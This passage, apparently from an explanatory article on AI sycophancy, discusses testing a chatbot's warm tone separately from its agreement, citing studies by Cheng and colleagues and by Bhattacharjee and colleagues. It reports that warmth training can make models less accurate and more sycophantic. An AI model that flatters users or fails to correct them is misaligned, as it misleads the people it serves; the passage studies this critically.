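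A developer can also test warmth and agreement separately, since users who found GPT-5 cold may have missed its predecessor's tone more than its flattery. Cheng and colleagues varied both and found that a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. So users could probably choose an answer's tone with little risk, as long as the choice doesn't affect whether the model corrects them. The developer would need to check this after training, because earlier research cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.
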